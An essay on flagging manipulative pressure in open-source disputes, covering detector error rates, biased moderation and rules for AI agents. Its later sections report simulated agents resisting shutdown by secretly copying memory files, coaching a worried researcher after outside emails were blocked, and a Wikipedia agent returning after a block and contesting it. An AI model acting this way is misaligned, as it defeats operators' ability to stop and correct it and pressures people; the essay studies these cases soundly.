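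A flag is still evidence of manipulation. The detector flags 90% of manipulative threads and 5% of legitimate ones, so by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 18. But that only raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:11, which means 11 of every 13 flagged threads are legitimate. For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of legitimate threads.

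The 1% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how common manipulative pressure is in open source. If the true rate were 10%, two in three flags would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of manipulative and legitimate threads, about 95% of flags would be right. A developer could honestly advertise that 95%, but at the assumed 1% rate, a maintainer using the same detector would find that 85% of its flags were wrong.

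The false positives may also fall mostly on one group. If newcomers write 3,000 of the 9,900 legitimate threads and the detector flags 10% of those, they receive 300 of the 495 false positives, about 61%, although they wrote only 30% of the legitimate threads. The detector flags 195 of the other 6,900 legitimate threads, or 2.8%, so a legitimate thread is about three and a half times as likely to be flagged if a newcomer wrote it.

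The developer might reply that a flag is equally reliable whoever wrote the thread. That would be true if newcomers also wrote 60 of the 100 manipulative threads and the detector caught 90% in both groups. Then 54 of the newcomers' 354 flags and 36 of the regulars' 231 would be right, which is between 15% and 16% for each group. The newcomers' complaint would also be true. When one group misbehaves more often than another, a detector that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness. A maintainer deciding how far to trust a flag needs the developer's figure, but the newcomers' figure measures what happens to people who did nothing wrong, which seems more important if a flag carries a penalty.

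### Why errors can fall unevenly

Newcomers often don't know local customs. Someone who moves from LLVM to the Linux kernel's networking list may not know that a bare "Ping." is considered rude there. People writing in a second language may leave out the softening phrases that native speakers add without thinking. "You must explain why you closed this" sounds like an order, but its author may have meant "Could you explain?" Some of them use AI tools to smooth their English, which can attract a different kind of suspicion.

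People whom a project treats unfairly have more to complain about. Suppose maintainers leave 40% of newcomers' requests unanswered but only 10% of regulars' requests, and everyone who gets no answer eventually sends a third reminder. A detector that flags third reminders will flag newcomers four times as often as regulars, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. It will also make newcomers appear to be behaving badly when the maintainers have neglected them.

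Hiding names from the detector wouldn't solve any of these problems, because the differences are in the messages themselves.

### Evidence of unequal review

Some of the best evidence is about how people review code. It suggests who may have more reason to complain, but it can't show that a detector would be unfair, because it doesn't cover how software flags complaints.

Terrell and colleagues studied gender on GitHub using about three million pull requests submitted up to April 2015. They found the stated gender of 1.4 million users by matching email addresses to public Google+ profiles. Projects merged 78.7% of women's requests and 74.6% of men's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among outsiders, people who weren't owners or collaborators of a project, acceptance was 12.0% lower for women and 3.8% lower for men when their profiles revealed their gender.

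The difference shrank when the researchers compared requests that were alike in other measured respects, with men's acceptance rate only 1.2% higher than women's among outsiders whose gender was apparent. Terrell and colleagues warn that even tiny differences can be statistically significant in a dataset this large. A 1.2% gap could still matter across thousands of contributors, though one contributor with one patch could not notice it.

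Researchers looked for unequal pushback in more than two million code reviews at Google from the first half of 2019, by over 30,000 employees in the United States. They identified high-pushback reviews using Egelman and colleagues' markers of unusually long reviews, and adjusted for the size of the change and the author's seniority. Within teams, women's odds of a high-pushback review were 21% higher than men's. Compared with white authors, the odds were 54% higher for Black authors, 42% higher for Asian authors and 15% higher for Hispanic or Latino authors. Authors aged 60 or over had more than three times the odds of those aged 18 to 24.

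Long reviews are often harmless, so the figures don't measure hostility directly. The researchers also couldn't rule out differences in code quality. They had expected Asian authors to face less pushback, and suggest that some may need longer to explain their code because English isn't their first language. If so, the result would be less clearly due to prejudice, but these contributors would still spend more time defending their work.

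### Rejected newcomers on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, software has helped people reject newcomers' work. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) studied why the number of active editors fell after 2007. To check whether later newcomers were worse, which could explain the decline, they sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had volunteers judge their first edits without seeing the dates. The volunteers sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people damaging pages for fun, people trying in good faith but failing, and people making valuable contributions.

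The share in the last two groups stayed fairly steady from 2006, at around 80%. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone by another editor in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The researchers had the impression that most of the rejections came from misunderstandings about the community's norms.

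Newcomers who had an edit undone were less likely to stay, even after the researchers allowed for the year and the number of edits. The study was observational, so something else about the rejected newcomers could explain part of the link. Researchers repeated much of the analysis on 740 other wikis and again found that rejected newcomers were less likely to stay.

Some editors undid changes using Huggle, a program that shows suspected vandalism and lets a person reject it with one click. Well-meaning newcomers whose edits were rejected with a tool of this kind seemed even less likely to stay, but that estimate is very uncertain. The figures on replies are clearer. When a newcomer posted on an article's discussion page after a rejection, editors who had undone the change by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the time on average. Another 918 newcomers tried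 to discuss a rejection with a fully automatic program, but none of the major ones could answer. Wikipedia's own advice recommends asking why an edit was rejected, and newcomers who do so are likely to find getting no reply more discouraging than the rejection.

### From dialect tests to newer detectors

Early evidence of biased flagging came from hate-speech detection. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem lay in the labels, as annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was in. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested, including one labelled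 by experts. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites Sap and colleagues for false-positive rates as high as 46% for African American English.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that it gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as that of standard American English. The number of messages flagged also depends on the cutoff a moderator chooses, so the flag rate may not be 1.8 times as high. Ghimire argues that this apparently neutral choice turns a biased score into discrimination. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which dialect alone led to disproportionate flags, even though the text didn't mention anyone's race.

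Bias can also enter through the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward models it tested matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language and often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. Someone who builds a detector from a language model therefore can't assume that it will treat dialects equally, although the study didn't test moderation.

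*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq. They tested five openly available systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current models for screening harmful text, in eleven languages. The test sentences included pairs that shared a slur or swear word, one hateful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating hateful from harmless sentences.

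Their results also show the danger of counting only false positives. The language that a system processes worst can appear to be treated most fairly, because a system that recognises nothing in a language will flag nothing in it. Its speakers can complain without being flagged, but the system also won't protect them from abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues propose detecting acts, such as demanding money or secrecy, instead of particular words. They haven't tested whether this would be fairer. In contribution disputes, it would probably help people whose dialect or blunt English sounds hostile. It wouldn't help everyone, because repeating a request is also an act, and people whom maintainers ignore do it more often.

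None of these studies tested a detector of manipulative pressure in open source. Their findings suggest that unequal errors are likely enough to check for, but the 10% and 2.8% in the example can't be derived from those findings.

### When flags made moderation fairer

Human moderators have biases too, and an automatic flag may correct some of them. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examines a Wikipedia tool that marks probably damaging edits with coloured dots. Editors who patrol recent changes often check edits by people without an account more closely, which the researchers call overprofiling. If the tool drew attention to bad edits by everyone, patrollers might check established users' edits more closely as well.

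The tool adds a dot to an edit when its predicted chance of being damaging passes a fixed threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump there in how often people undo them is probably an effect of the dot. The researchers compared edits close to the thresholds on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The table gives their estimates of how often editors undid other people's edits within 48 hours.

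| Threshold and type of editor | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", with account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", with account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the first two thresholds, flagging narrowed the gap in how often editors undid edits by people with and without accounts. At "likely damaging", the gap fell from 18 percentage points to less than six. It narrowed because editors undid more edits from both groups, with a larger increase for people with accounts. At the highest threshold, "very likely damaging", the effect of flagging was slightly stronger for people without accounts.

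The results for user pages, Wikipedia's version of a profile, were the opposite. Not having one is a sign of a newcomer, and a "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap from less than two points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that patrollers may not have been especially suspicious of these newcomers before, so the flag had little bias to correct and may have added some.

The researchers also looked at rejections that a third person later reversed, a rough sign that the community thought them unfair. For people without accounts, a "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of such rejections from 3.08% to 2.81%, and a "very likely damaging" flag from 3.33% to 2.92%. For people without user pages, they found no clear change. If a newcomer leaves after an unfair rejection, a third person may never notice it, so the true number could be higher.

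These results are encouraging for flagging in some conditions, but they concern damaged encyclopedia pages. A patroller can usually tell whether an edit has ruined a paragraph, but it is much harder to tell whether a contributor is exploiting a maintainer's guilt. Annotators whose labels might train a detector often disagree about that.

### Credibility, anger and complaint

Suppose a detector flags Ana's third request for an explanation, and the flag appears next to her name. The maintainer has an excuse not to read her message closely. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

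A maintainer tired of chatbot-written patches may doubt Ana's report by honest mistake, which Fricker wouldn't call testimonial injustice. Being new to a project also differs from the social identities that most concerned Fricker, because it is temporary and doesn't affect how people treat Ana elsewhere. Fricker's idea fits better if the maintainer assumes that a woman must be overreacting, or takes clumsy English as a sign of poor reasoning. A detector that flags some groups more often makes this worse, even if prejudice isn't the cause, because it gives readers a respectable-looking reason to believe those groups less.

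In "The Aptness of Anger" (2018), Amia Srinivasan distinguishes whether someone has good reason to be angry from whether their anger will do any good. Telling people to calm down for the sake of their cause may be sound tactical advice, but it doesn't address whether somebody wronged them. Srinivasan argues that having to choose between justified anger and one's own interests is a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice. A detector that flags anger would impose this choice automatically, and it could easily have flagged Sage Sharp's emails to the Linux kernel mailing list.

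Her argument doesn't excuse every furious message. Anger can be out of proportion, since being told "not a good fit" justifies annoyance with a volunteer but not hatred. It can also be misdirected, as when a contributor blames one maintainer for a policy that others wrote. Even someone with excellent reasons to be angry can express that anger by threatening people.

Sara Ahmed's *Complaint!* (2021) draws on testimony from students and academics who complained about harassment, bullying and unequal working conditions at universities. Some described procedures that wore them out and institutions that treated the person complaining as the problem. Something similar could happen to Ana. A reader who starts at her fourth message may see only a contributor who won't let go, without realizing that her earlier messages went unanswered.

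Ahmed collected accounts from people who had complained, so her book can't show how often complaints are mistaken. Universities also have staff, money and legal duties that a volunteer looking after a date library doesn't have. But her point about procedure is useful even in a small project. A moderator should check how many of Ana's messages the project made necessary before holding them against her.

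People can also misuse the charge of tone policing. If a contributor correctly reports a leap-year bug but calls the maintainer an idiot, being right doesn't excuse the insult. The maintainer can reply, "You're right about 29 February, and I'll fix it. Don't call me an idiot again." This takes the complaint seriously despite its tone, without requiring a volunteer to put up with abuse.

### What missed pressure costs maintainers

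A maintainer could fairly object that the caution about flags favoured so far also harms people. The detector in the example already misses ten manipulative threads, and each may fall to one unpaid person who has no complaints department to pass it to. Maintainers, like contributors, can be women, disabled, poor or writing in a second language. A rule that gives every accuser the benefit of the doubt may leave maintainers to deal with people who have learned to present bullying as a complaint about injustice.

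Some evidence suggests that harsh messages drive some people away more than others. For *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (2022), Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues surveyed 93 people about negative feedback on code. Nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate negative feedback in the previous year. Women considered destructive criticism less appropriate than men did, and were less motivated to keep working with the person who gave it. The study covers criticism from reviewers, not pressure on maintainers, but hostility toward maintainers probably hurts people too.

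A project can reduce false positives by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss more manipulative pressure. Suppose a stricter setting flags 1% of legitimate threads but catches only 60 of the 100 manipulative ones. False positives fall from 495 to 99, and missed manipulative threads rise from 10 to 40. This spares 396 innocent contributors and exposes maintainers to 30 more manipulative threads, or about 13 contributors spared for each additional thread missed.

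Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a ban, 13 wrongful bans seem far too many to stop one manipulative thread. But it may be reasonable to ask 13 innocent people a polite question that takes ten seconds to answer if doing so protects a maintainer from weeks of pressure. Projects should therefore decide how to respond to flags before they choose the detector's setting.

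Sabadin and colleagues give another reason to consider both kinds of error. Lowering a detector's sensitivity for a particular dialect reduces false positives for its speakers but also leaves them less protected from abuse. A project that lowered sensitivity for everyone who seemed to be new would likewise leave newcomers less protected, and would also help people running sockpuppets, which are nearly always new accounts.

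### What to do after a flag

A flag can lead to several responses, some much easier to reverse than others.

| Response | If the complaint was legitimate | If the pressure was real |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompt to the writer | A few seconds lost, perhaps some irritation | Careless people may stop; determined ones can rephrase |
| Second reader | A short wait | Someone can check claims and earlier answers, if the project has someone to ask |
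| Delay before the message appears | An urgent bug report arrives late | The maintainer gets a rest, but the message still arrives |
| Ban | The contributor loses their chance to take part, and perhaps their reputation | That account stops, though its owner may open another |

A private prompt is usually the best first step. In the version of Ana's story where the maintainer had answered the day before, she could see this note before posting: "The maintainer replied to this question yesterday. Do you still want to send your message?" If she had missed the reply, she would read it and probably delete her message. If the detector was wrong about the thread, she could still send it. The prompt should concern something she can check, rather than police her tone with a message like "Your message sounds angry, try being nicer".

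A manipulator can use prompts to practise getting past the detector, and prompts don't help a maintainer who is already being worn down. A second reader, ideally someone outside the dispute, can help in both cases.

The second reader shouldn't see the flag before reading the thread. On Wikipedia, a coloured dot roughly tripled the chance that someone would undo an edit at the "maybe damaging" threshold, although edits just above and just below the threshold were almost equally good. A second reader who sees the flag first may repeat the detector's mistake. To avoid this, a project could mix flagged and unflagged threads, and ask the reader which claims are false and which answers the contributor ignored.

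Even good readers won't remove every error. Suppose they clear 90% of the 495 false positives and correctly confirm 90% of the 90 manipulative threads. Reading all 585 threads at ten minutes each would take 97.5 hours. About 50 innocent contributors and 81 manipulative ones would remain flagged, so nearly four in ten of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for asking someone to stop sending reminders, but it is too high for banning them.

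Delays are useful when many people arrive at once, for example after an angry post with a large audience, but they are less suitable for a single complaint. A contributor who has waited five weeks for an answer shouldn't have to wait longer because a program flagged the fifth reminder, and somebody reporting data loss may need an answer that day. A project could let urgent reports through and hold only repeated comments.

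A ban needs evidence that would persuade a fair reader without the detector's flag, such as proven sockpuppets, a serious threat, or repeated contact after a clear request to stop. Moderators may have to act at once if someone posts malicious code or a maintainer's home address. They can remove the material and suspend the account first, then review the decision.

Contributors need to know about any action taken on their messages and be able to challenge it. A notice should identify the message, give the reason and name someone to ask. For example, it could say, "We've hidden your comment of 3 May because it says nobody gave you a reason, and the maintainer gave one on 2 May. You can correct it, or ask Priya, who wasn't involved, to look again." Ana could answer this more easily than "Your comment violated our community standards."

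Moderators can reasonably give attackers less detail in a notice, since the details could help them do better next time. A moderator who suspects sockpuppets might keep the technical evidence private but still say that the accounts appear to share an owner. An honest person could respond to that, perhaps by explaining that the accounts belong to two colleagues who work in the same office.

Appeals also show a project some of its mistakes, but a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the flags are accurate. Newcomers are likely to leave without appealing, as many on Wikipedia seem to have done after a rejection, and people who write English confidently may be the most willing to argue. A project that keeps using a detector should regularly check random samples of flagged and unflagged threads, and compare newcomers with regulars. If it checked 400 legitimate threads by newcomers and found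 that 40 had been flagged, it could estimate the false-positive rate for newcomers at 10%, give or take about three percentage points.

Most small projects won't do any of this. Someone who maintains a library alone has no one like Priya and can't spend a weekend auditing 400 threads. But they can still answer once and mute the thread, which leaves Ana free to report the next bug she finds.

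## Whether AI agents should meet a different standard

If a maintainer answers Ana once and mutes the thread, she will probably grumble and find something else to do. An AI agent, a system that writes code and posts comments with little human approval of each step, can open a new thread a minute later and do the same in hundreds of other projects overnight. Several large projects now have separate rules for agents. Arguments about those rules tend to mix up three questions:

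- Is the same act, such as lying about a bug, equally wrong whether a person or an agent does it?
- Should agents have fewer permissions than people, even if they have done nothing wrong?
- Who answers for what an agent does?

AI agents could be held to the same rules of conduct as people and still face extra restrictions. Similarly, speeding is as wrong for a learner driver as for anyone else, but a learner can't drive alone, even if they have never sped.

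### The same act

A maintainer who believes a false claim will make the same bad decision whether the claim came from a person or an AI agent. The fake accounts that Mythos 5 used to endorse its own code would have been just as misleading if a person had run them. Likewise, a test that shows the code failing on 29 February is useful whoever wrote it.

Intent is a more awkward criterion to apply to agents. On Klenk's account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method shows anyone a reason. If agents don't care about anything, all their messages might count as manipulative, even one that consists of a failing test, which would be absurd. It makes more sense to ask what the agent's choice of message depended on. Researchers can investigate that better with an agent than with a person, because an agent can be rerun with one fact changed. For example, if an agent seems to be exploiting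 a maintainer's tiredness, its operator (the person or organisation running it) could delete the maintainer's remark about being tired, run the agent again and see whether the message changes.

An agent can also pressure someone without lying. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, discovered that a company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company's leaders told Atlas to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her the evidence, warned her that the files might soon disappear and thanked her for "not just walking away", while telling her that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. Atlas helped her word a question, which she eventually posted to outside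 researchers.

Atlas's concern was legitimate, Jenny often started the conversations, and Atlas warned her about the risks. But she had said she didn't know if she could do it, and Atlas kept sending updates. Readers could reasonably call this support or pressure, and would probably be just as divided if a senior colleague had sent the same messages. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to score this kind of coaching, because each step looked reasonable by itself. They were searching for failures, so the case doesn't show how common such coaching is.

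### "Judge the code, not the coder"

People who want agents to have the same permissions as humans can point out that users don't care who fixed a bug. If an agent sends a correct ten-line fix for Ana's date problem and the maintainer refuses it because an agent wrote it, the library's users keep getting wrong dates. Such refusals also encourage contributors to hide their use of AI. MJ Rathbun's demand that maintainers judge the code, not the coder, isn't a bad argument just because it came with a nasty blog post.

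Linus Torvalds similarly holds that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they used, including AI. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that he made this point to Laurent Pinchart, a developer who argued in October that the kernel still needed a way to set expectations for patches written with AI. Torvalds sarcastically told Pinchart to stop using compilers and write his code in assembler, a language much closer to what the machine runs.

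This still involves judging the coder to some extent, though. Maintainers care whether a contributor understands a patch because they will have questions during review and may find bugs afterwards. They judge human coders too, for instance when they trust a regular contributor more than Ana. Equal treatment therefore has to take account of who the contributor is. It could mean asking the same questions about agents that maintainers already ask about people, and agents may do worse on some of them.

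### Cheap messages

Suppose an operator has an agent send one polite follow-up a week to each of 2,000 projects. If each message takes a maintainer five minutes to handle, the messages create about 167 hours of work a week for maintainers, more than four full-time jobs. A person who spent five minutes writing each message would need almost every hour in the week, so nobody does this by hand. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's current guideline on AI, as saying, "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

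The messages can be a burden even when they aren't hostile. Willison (2026) recalls that AI Village, a project that runs agents, spammed prominent open-source figures with "acts of kindness" in December 2025. Maintainers also can no longer take a long, careful message as a sign that its author made an effort. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, warns in its AI policy that large language models (LLMs) imitate high-effort contributors well. Maintainers therefore feel pressure to give more feedback than a submitter's effort deserves.

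Some people also send far too many messages, using templates or paid staff, so the difference between them and AI agents is one of degree, though a very large one. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says that nuisance contributions had always been a problem, but that the project managed without a formal ban until LLMs made the problem worse.

The problem extends to people who use AI to argue. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling quotes a complaint that people who report security flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, "go to extreme efforts to argue and insist" on a finding but don't write a fix. A rule that covered only unsupervised agents would not apply to them.

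The time it takes to read messages is therefore a good reason to limit their volume, whoever sends them. A limit should count everything an operator sends through all their accounts, or they could avoid it by opening more. LLVM's developers have a "golden rule" that a change must be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The rule applies equally well to a person working from a template.

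### Accounts with nothing to lose

If Ana is banned, she loses her place in the project and may be upset, whereas a banned agent loses an account, and its operator may treat the ban as a technical fault.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that returned after being blocked. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors discovered that an account writing articles about AI safety was an agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Within about a week, the agent was posting again on its own talk page, which blocked users can usually still edit, and this time the string didn't work. An editor who checked the agent's public code found evidence that its operator had changed the code in between.

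Humans with throwaway accounts also have little to lose. Whoever ran the accounts that pressured xz's maintainer could have abandoned them at any time. But agents make such accounts much easier to run in large numbers. Shambaugh, the maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without being traced.

Because sanctions are weak, projects are justified in being more cautious toward any contributor with nothing to lose. A pseudonymous developer with ten years of good work has a lot to lose, and so does someone who runs an agent under their own name and wants other projects to keep accepting its patches.

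### Nobody to train

Maintainers often spend more time helping a newcomer than they would spend fixing the bug themselves. LLVM's developers explain that maintainers used to review almost anything because posting a change suggested that its author might become a long-term contributor.

Suppose a patch saves a project one hour and takes two to review. If one newcomer in 20 becomes a regular who later saves the project 40 hours, reviewing a newcomer's patch brings an average of two hours of future help, so the review is worthwhile. An agent's patch that brings no future help takes an hour longer to review than it saves. But if the patch fixes a data-corruption bug that would have taken ten hours to track down, it is worth reviewing even if its author never contributes again.

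This is a strong reason to keep beginner tasks for people, but a much weaker reason to reject an important fix. LLVM's developers forbid using AI to fix beginner issues, and according to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for them. The same reason also applies to some humans, such as an experienced engineer who fixes one bug at work and never returns.

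Operators can learn from reviews too, if they read them. Under LLVM's policy, contributors should be able to answer questions about their work themselves, because passing a maintainer's feedback to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow".

### How agents' pull requests fare

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 GitHub projects. Projects merged 28.3% of them within a minute and accepted 68.7% of the rest. Hardly anyone can review a stranger's code in a minute, so many of the requests merged that fast probably came from people who were using agents on their own projects and had already seen the code.

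The researchers also looked for abandonment, which they called ghosting. They counted a request as abandoned if it received human feedback, got no new code for more than 14 days afterwards and was rejected. Of 2,364 requests with human feedback, 3.8% (about 90) were abandoned. The rate ranged from 0.9% for the agent Devin to 10.0% for OpenAI's Codex.

Dao and colleagues conclude that agents do well on small, clear tasks but struggle with revisions that humans usually handle easily. But they didn't compare the agents with humans, and people abandon patches too, often after a discouraging review. An agent may stop only because its operator never passed on the feedback. That would still waste the reviewer's time, but the operator would be to blame.

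Researchers mention signs of possible "bot bias", where maintainers may reject agents' requests faster. They might do so out of prejudice, because the patches are obviously bad, or because the project bans agents. Telling these causes apart would take an experiment, such as showing consenting reviewers the same patches under human and agent names.

A quick refusal isn't unfair if the maintainer gives a reason. Raskin and colleagues collected requests labelled as slop, many of which never got one. LLVM maintainers can paste in a standard reply that links to the policy and asks why the change is worth reviewing. Doing so takes a few seconds, and a person wrongly suspected of being an agent can answer the reply.

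Dao and colleagues also built a model that predicts which requests will take the most effort to review, mainly from their size and the files they touch. The 20% of requests that the model ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones. They suggest quickly rejecting complex requests that come without a plan, unless they are linked to a known issue. Projects could use such a filter on everyone's requests, but they should first check how it handles requests from people, because it was trained only on requests from agents.

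### Who answers for an agent

An operator chooses where an agent works, writes its instructions and gives it access to accounts, so the operator should normally answer for what the agent does. That means at least correcting its false claims, removing its attacks and replying to the people affected.

An operator can be responsible for what an agent does without deserving all the blame. The owner of a gentle dog that bites a postman should pay for the damage, but an owner who trained the dog to bite would deserve more blame. Likewise, an operator who told an agent to write a smear deserves more blame than one whose agent wrote it unexpectedly. Not having read the agent's messages is a poor excuse, however, because an operator who chooses not to read them leaves the agent unsupervised.

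Operators also need to be able to stop their agents. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues modelled on the matplotlib incident, an operator told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to close its pull requests and write a final post. Although it had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, it copied its memory files to a public blog repository and asked readers to make their own copies. When told to remove the backup, it removed the visible request to readers and made a secret copy. This was one simulated case from a deliberate search for bad behaviour, but it suggests that revoking an agent's access to its accounts is safer than relying on its cooperation.

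If an agent deceives people despite careful instructions, the company that made the model shares the responsibility. A volunteer with a complaint will usually get a response more easily from the operator than from a large AI company, if they can find out who the operator is.

CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports on an AI agent, "Kai Gritun", whose GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI. The agent emailed Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the PouchDB database, to offer help. In the email, it described itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited "6+ merged PRs" (pull requests) on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun also ran on.

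Offering help isn't manipulative, and Kai Gritun's patches may have been good. But maintainers also use a contributor's merged work to decide whether to trust them next time. Socket worries that agents could build reputations in many projects, which somebody could later use for an attack. Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust in a single project, xz, before putting a backdoor in it. An agent's record is also unusually easy to misread, because its operator could replace the model or the instructions overnight and keep the name.

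Human accounts can change hands too, and employees may submit code that their managers chose. A reasonable rule would therefore require someone reachable who has something at stake, but not always their legal name. The small Amsterdam project's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* adds a rule requiring "identifiable human participants". If that means legal names, it will exclude people with good reasons to use a pseudonym.

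### Whose grievance is it?

After the second attempt to shut it down, TomWikiAssist posted a complaint about the editors. It cited Wikipedia's civility rule against an editor who had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and it described the use of the shutdown string as harassment. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on its operator, although it had published a name for that person itself.

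The agent accepted that the block followed Wikipedia's policies, Gizmodo reports. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the agent's main complaint was that editors had asked who controlled it instead of evaluating its edits. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as writing that editors had interrogated it "about whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

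Editors can check whether somebody broke the civility rule without deciding what an agent is. Whether the insult wronged the agent depends on whether it has interests of its own, which nobody currently knows how to settle. The agent's objection to being questioned is weaker, because Wikipedia requires approval for bots. Editors therefore had good reason to ask who was responsible for this one, just as they could ask a human whether a company was paying for their edits.

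It is also unclear how much of the protest was the agent's idea. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, a company's chief technology officer, confirmed that he ran the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. Humans also voice grievances that aren't their own, as lawyers do for clients, but the other side can identify a lawyer's client.

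An agent's report of a mistake deserves attention whether or not the agent is entitled to complain. If an agent points out that a merged patch still gets 29 February wrong, the maintainer should look, but they needn't apologise to the agent for the delay.

Appeals about policy fall in between. Shambaugh wrote in the matplotlib thread that unsolicited advocacy from agents about the project's AI policy wasn't a productive contribution. A new argument from an agent could still be a good one, but a thousand agents repeating it wouldn't show that a thousand contributors wanted a different policy.

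### Assistance, delegation and unsupervised action

In many disputes about "AI comments", people confuse three ways of using AI. If Ana drafts a complaint in Portuguese and checks an AI translation before posting it, she has had help with writing. If she tells an agent to find out why the maintainer closed her patch and argue for it, she has delegated the argument to the agent. If an agent finds a bug itself, submits a fix and argues with the maintainer while its operator is asleep, it is acting without supervision.

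Maintainers should treat the translated complaint as Ana's. NumPy's *AI Policy* allows contributors to use AI for translation or grammar, but not otherwise to speak for them. Matplotlib's maintainers also allow translation and proofreading but ask contributors to stay close to their original wording.

Those exceptions may be too narrow for some disabled people. Someone who finds typing painful might dictate a few words and ask an AI to write the rest, and someone with a language disorder might need help finding the words. What they send can still be exactly what they mean. Matplotlib's guide also forbids agents to comment on GitHub directly, which, read literally, could stop someone from having an agent post a comment that they had approved but couldn't easily post themselves. LLVM's rule is better here because it bans agents from acting "without human approval", so an agent could post a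 comment that a person had approved.

Cases where an agent argues on someone's behalf are harder to judge. Ana may have a real grievance, and a maintainer who ignores it because an agent wrote the message is ignoring her. But if she never reads the replies, the maintainer is spending time on a conversation she isn't part of. It seems fair for the maintainer to write, "I'm happy to explain this to Ana. Could she reply with a line herself?" She could use a translator or an assistive tool to write it. If she isn't willing to make that effort, she has little reason to complain that the maintainer won't talk to her agent.

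When an AI agent acts without supervision, there may be no person with a grievance behind it, so a maintainer who refuses to argue with it is unlikely to wrong anyone. Users may still lose a useful fix, which is a reason to read the agent's evidence before closing the thread.

### What projects and platforms require

The large projects all make humans responsible for contributions, but they disagree about disclosure. The Linux kernel's developers have changed their minds about disclosure. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed in 2025 that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*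 shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising.

In October, senior kernel developers agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in a recent development cycle carried it, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Reviewers learn very little from a tag that most people leave off, and honest contributors who include it face suspicion that others avoid.

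The Linux kernel's developers still hold humans responsible for contributions. Under the project's current *AI Coding Assistants* document, only a human can sign off a patch, and an AI assistant "must never send anything itself".

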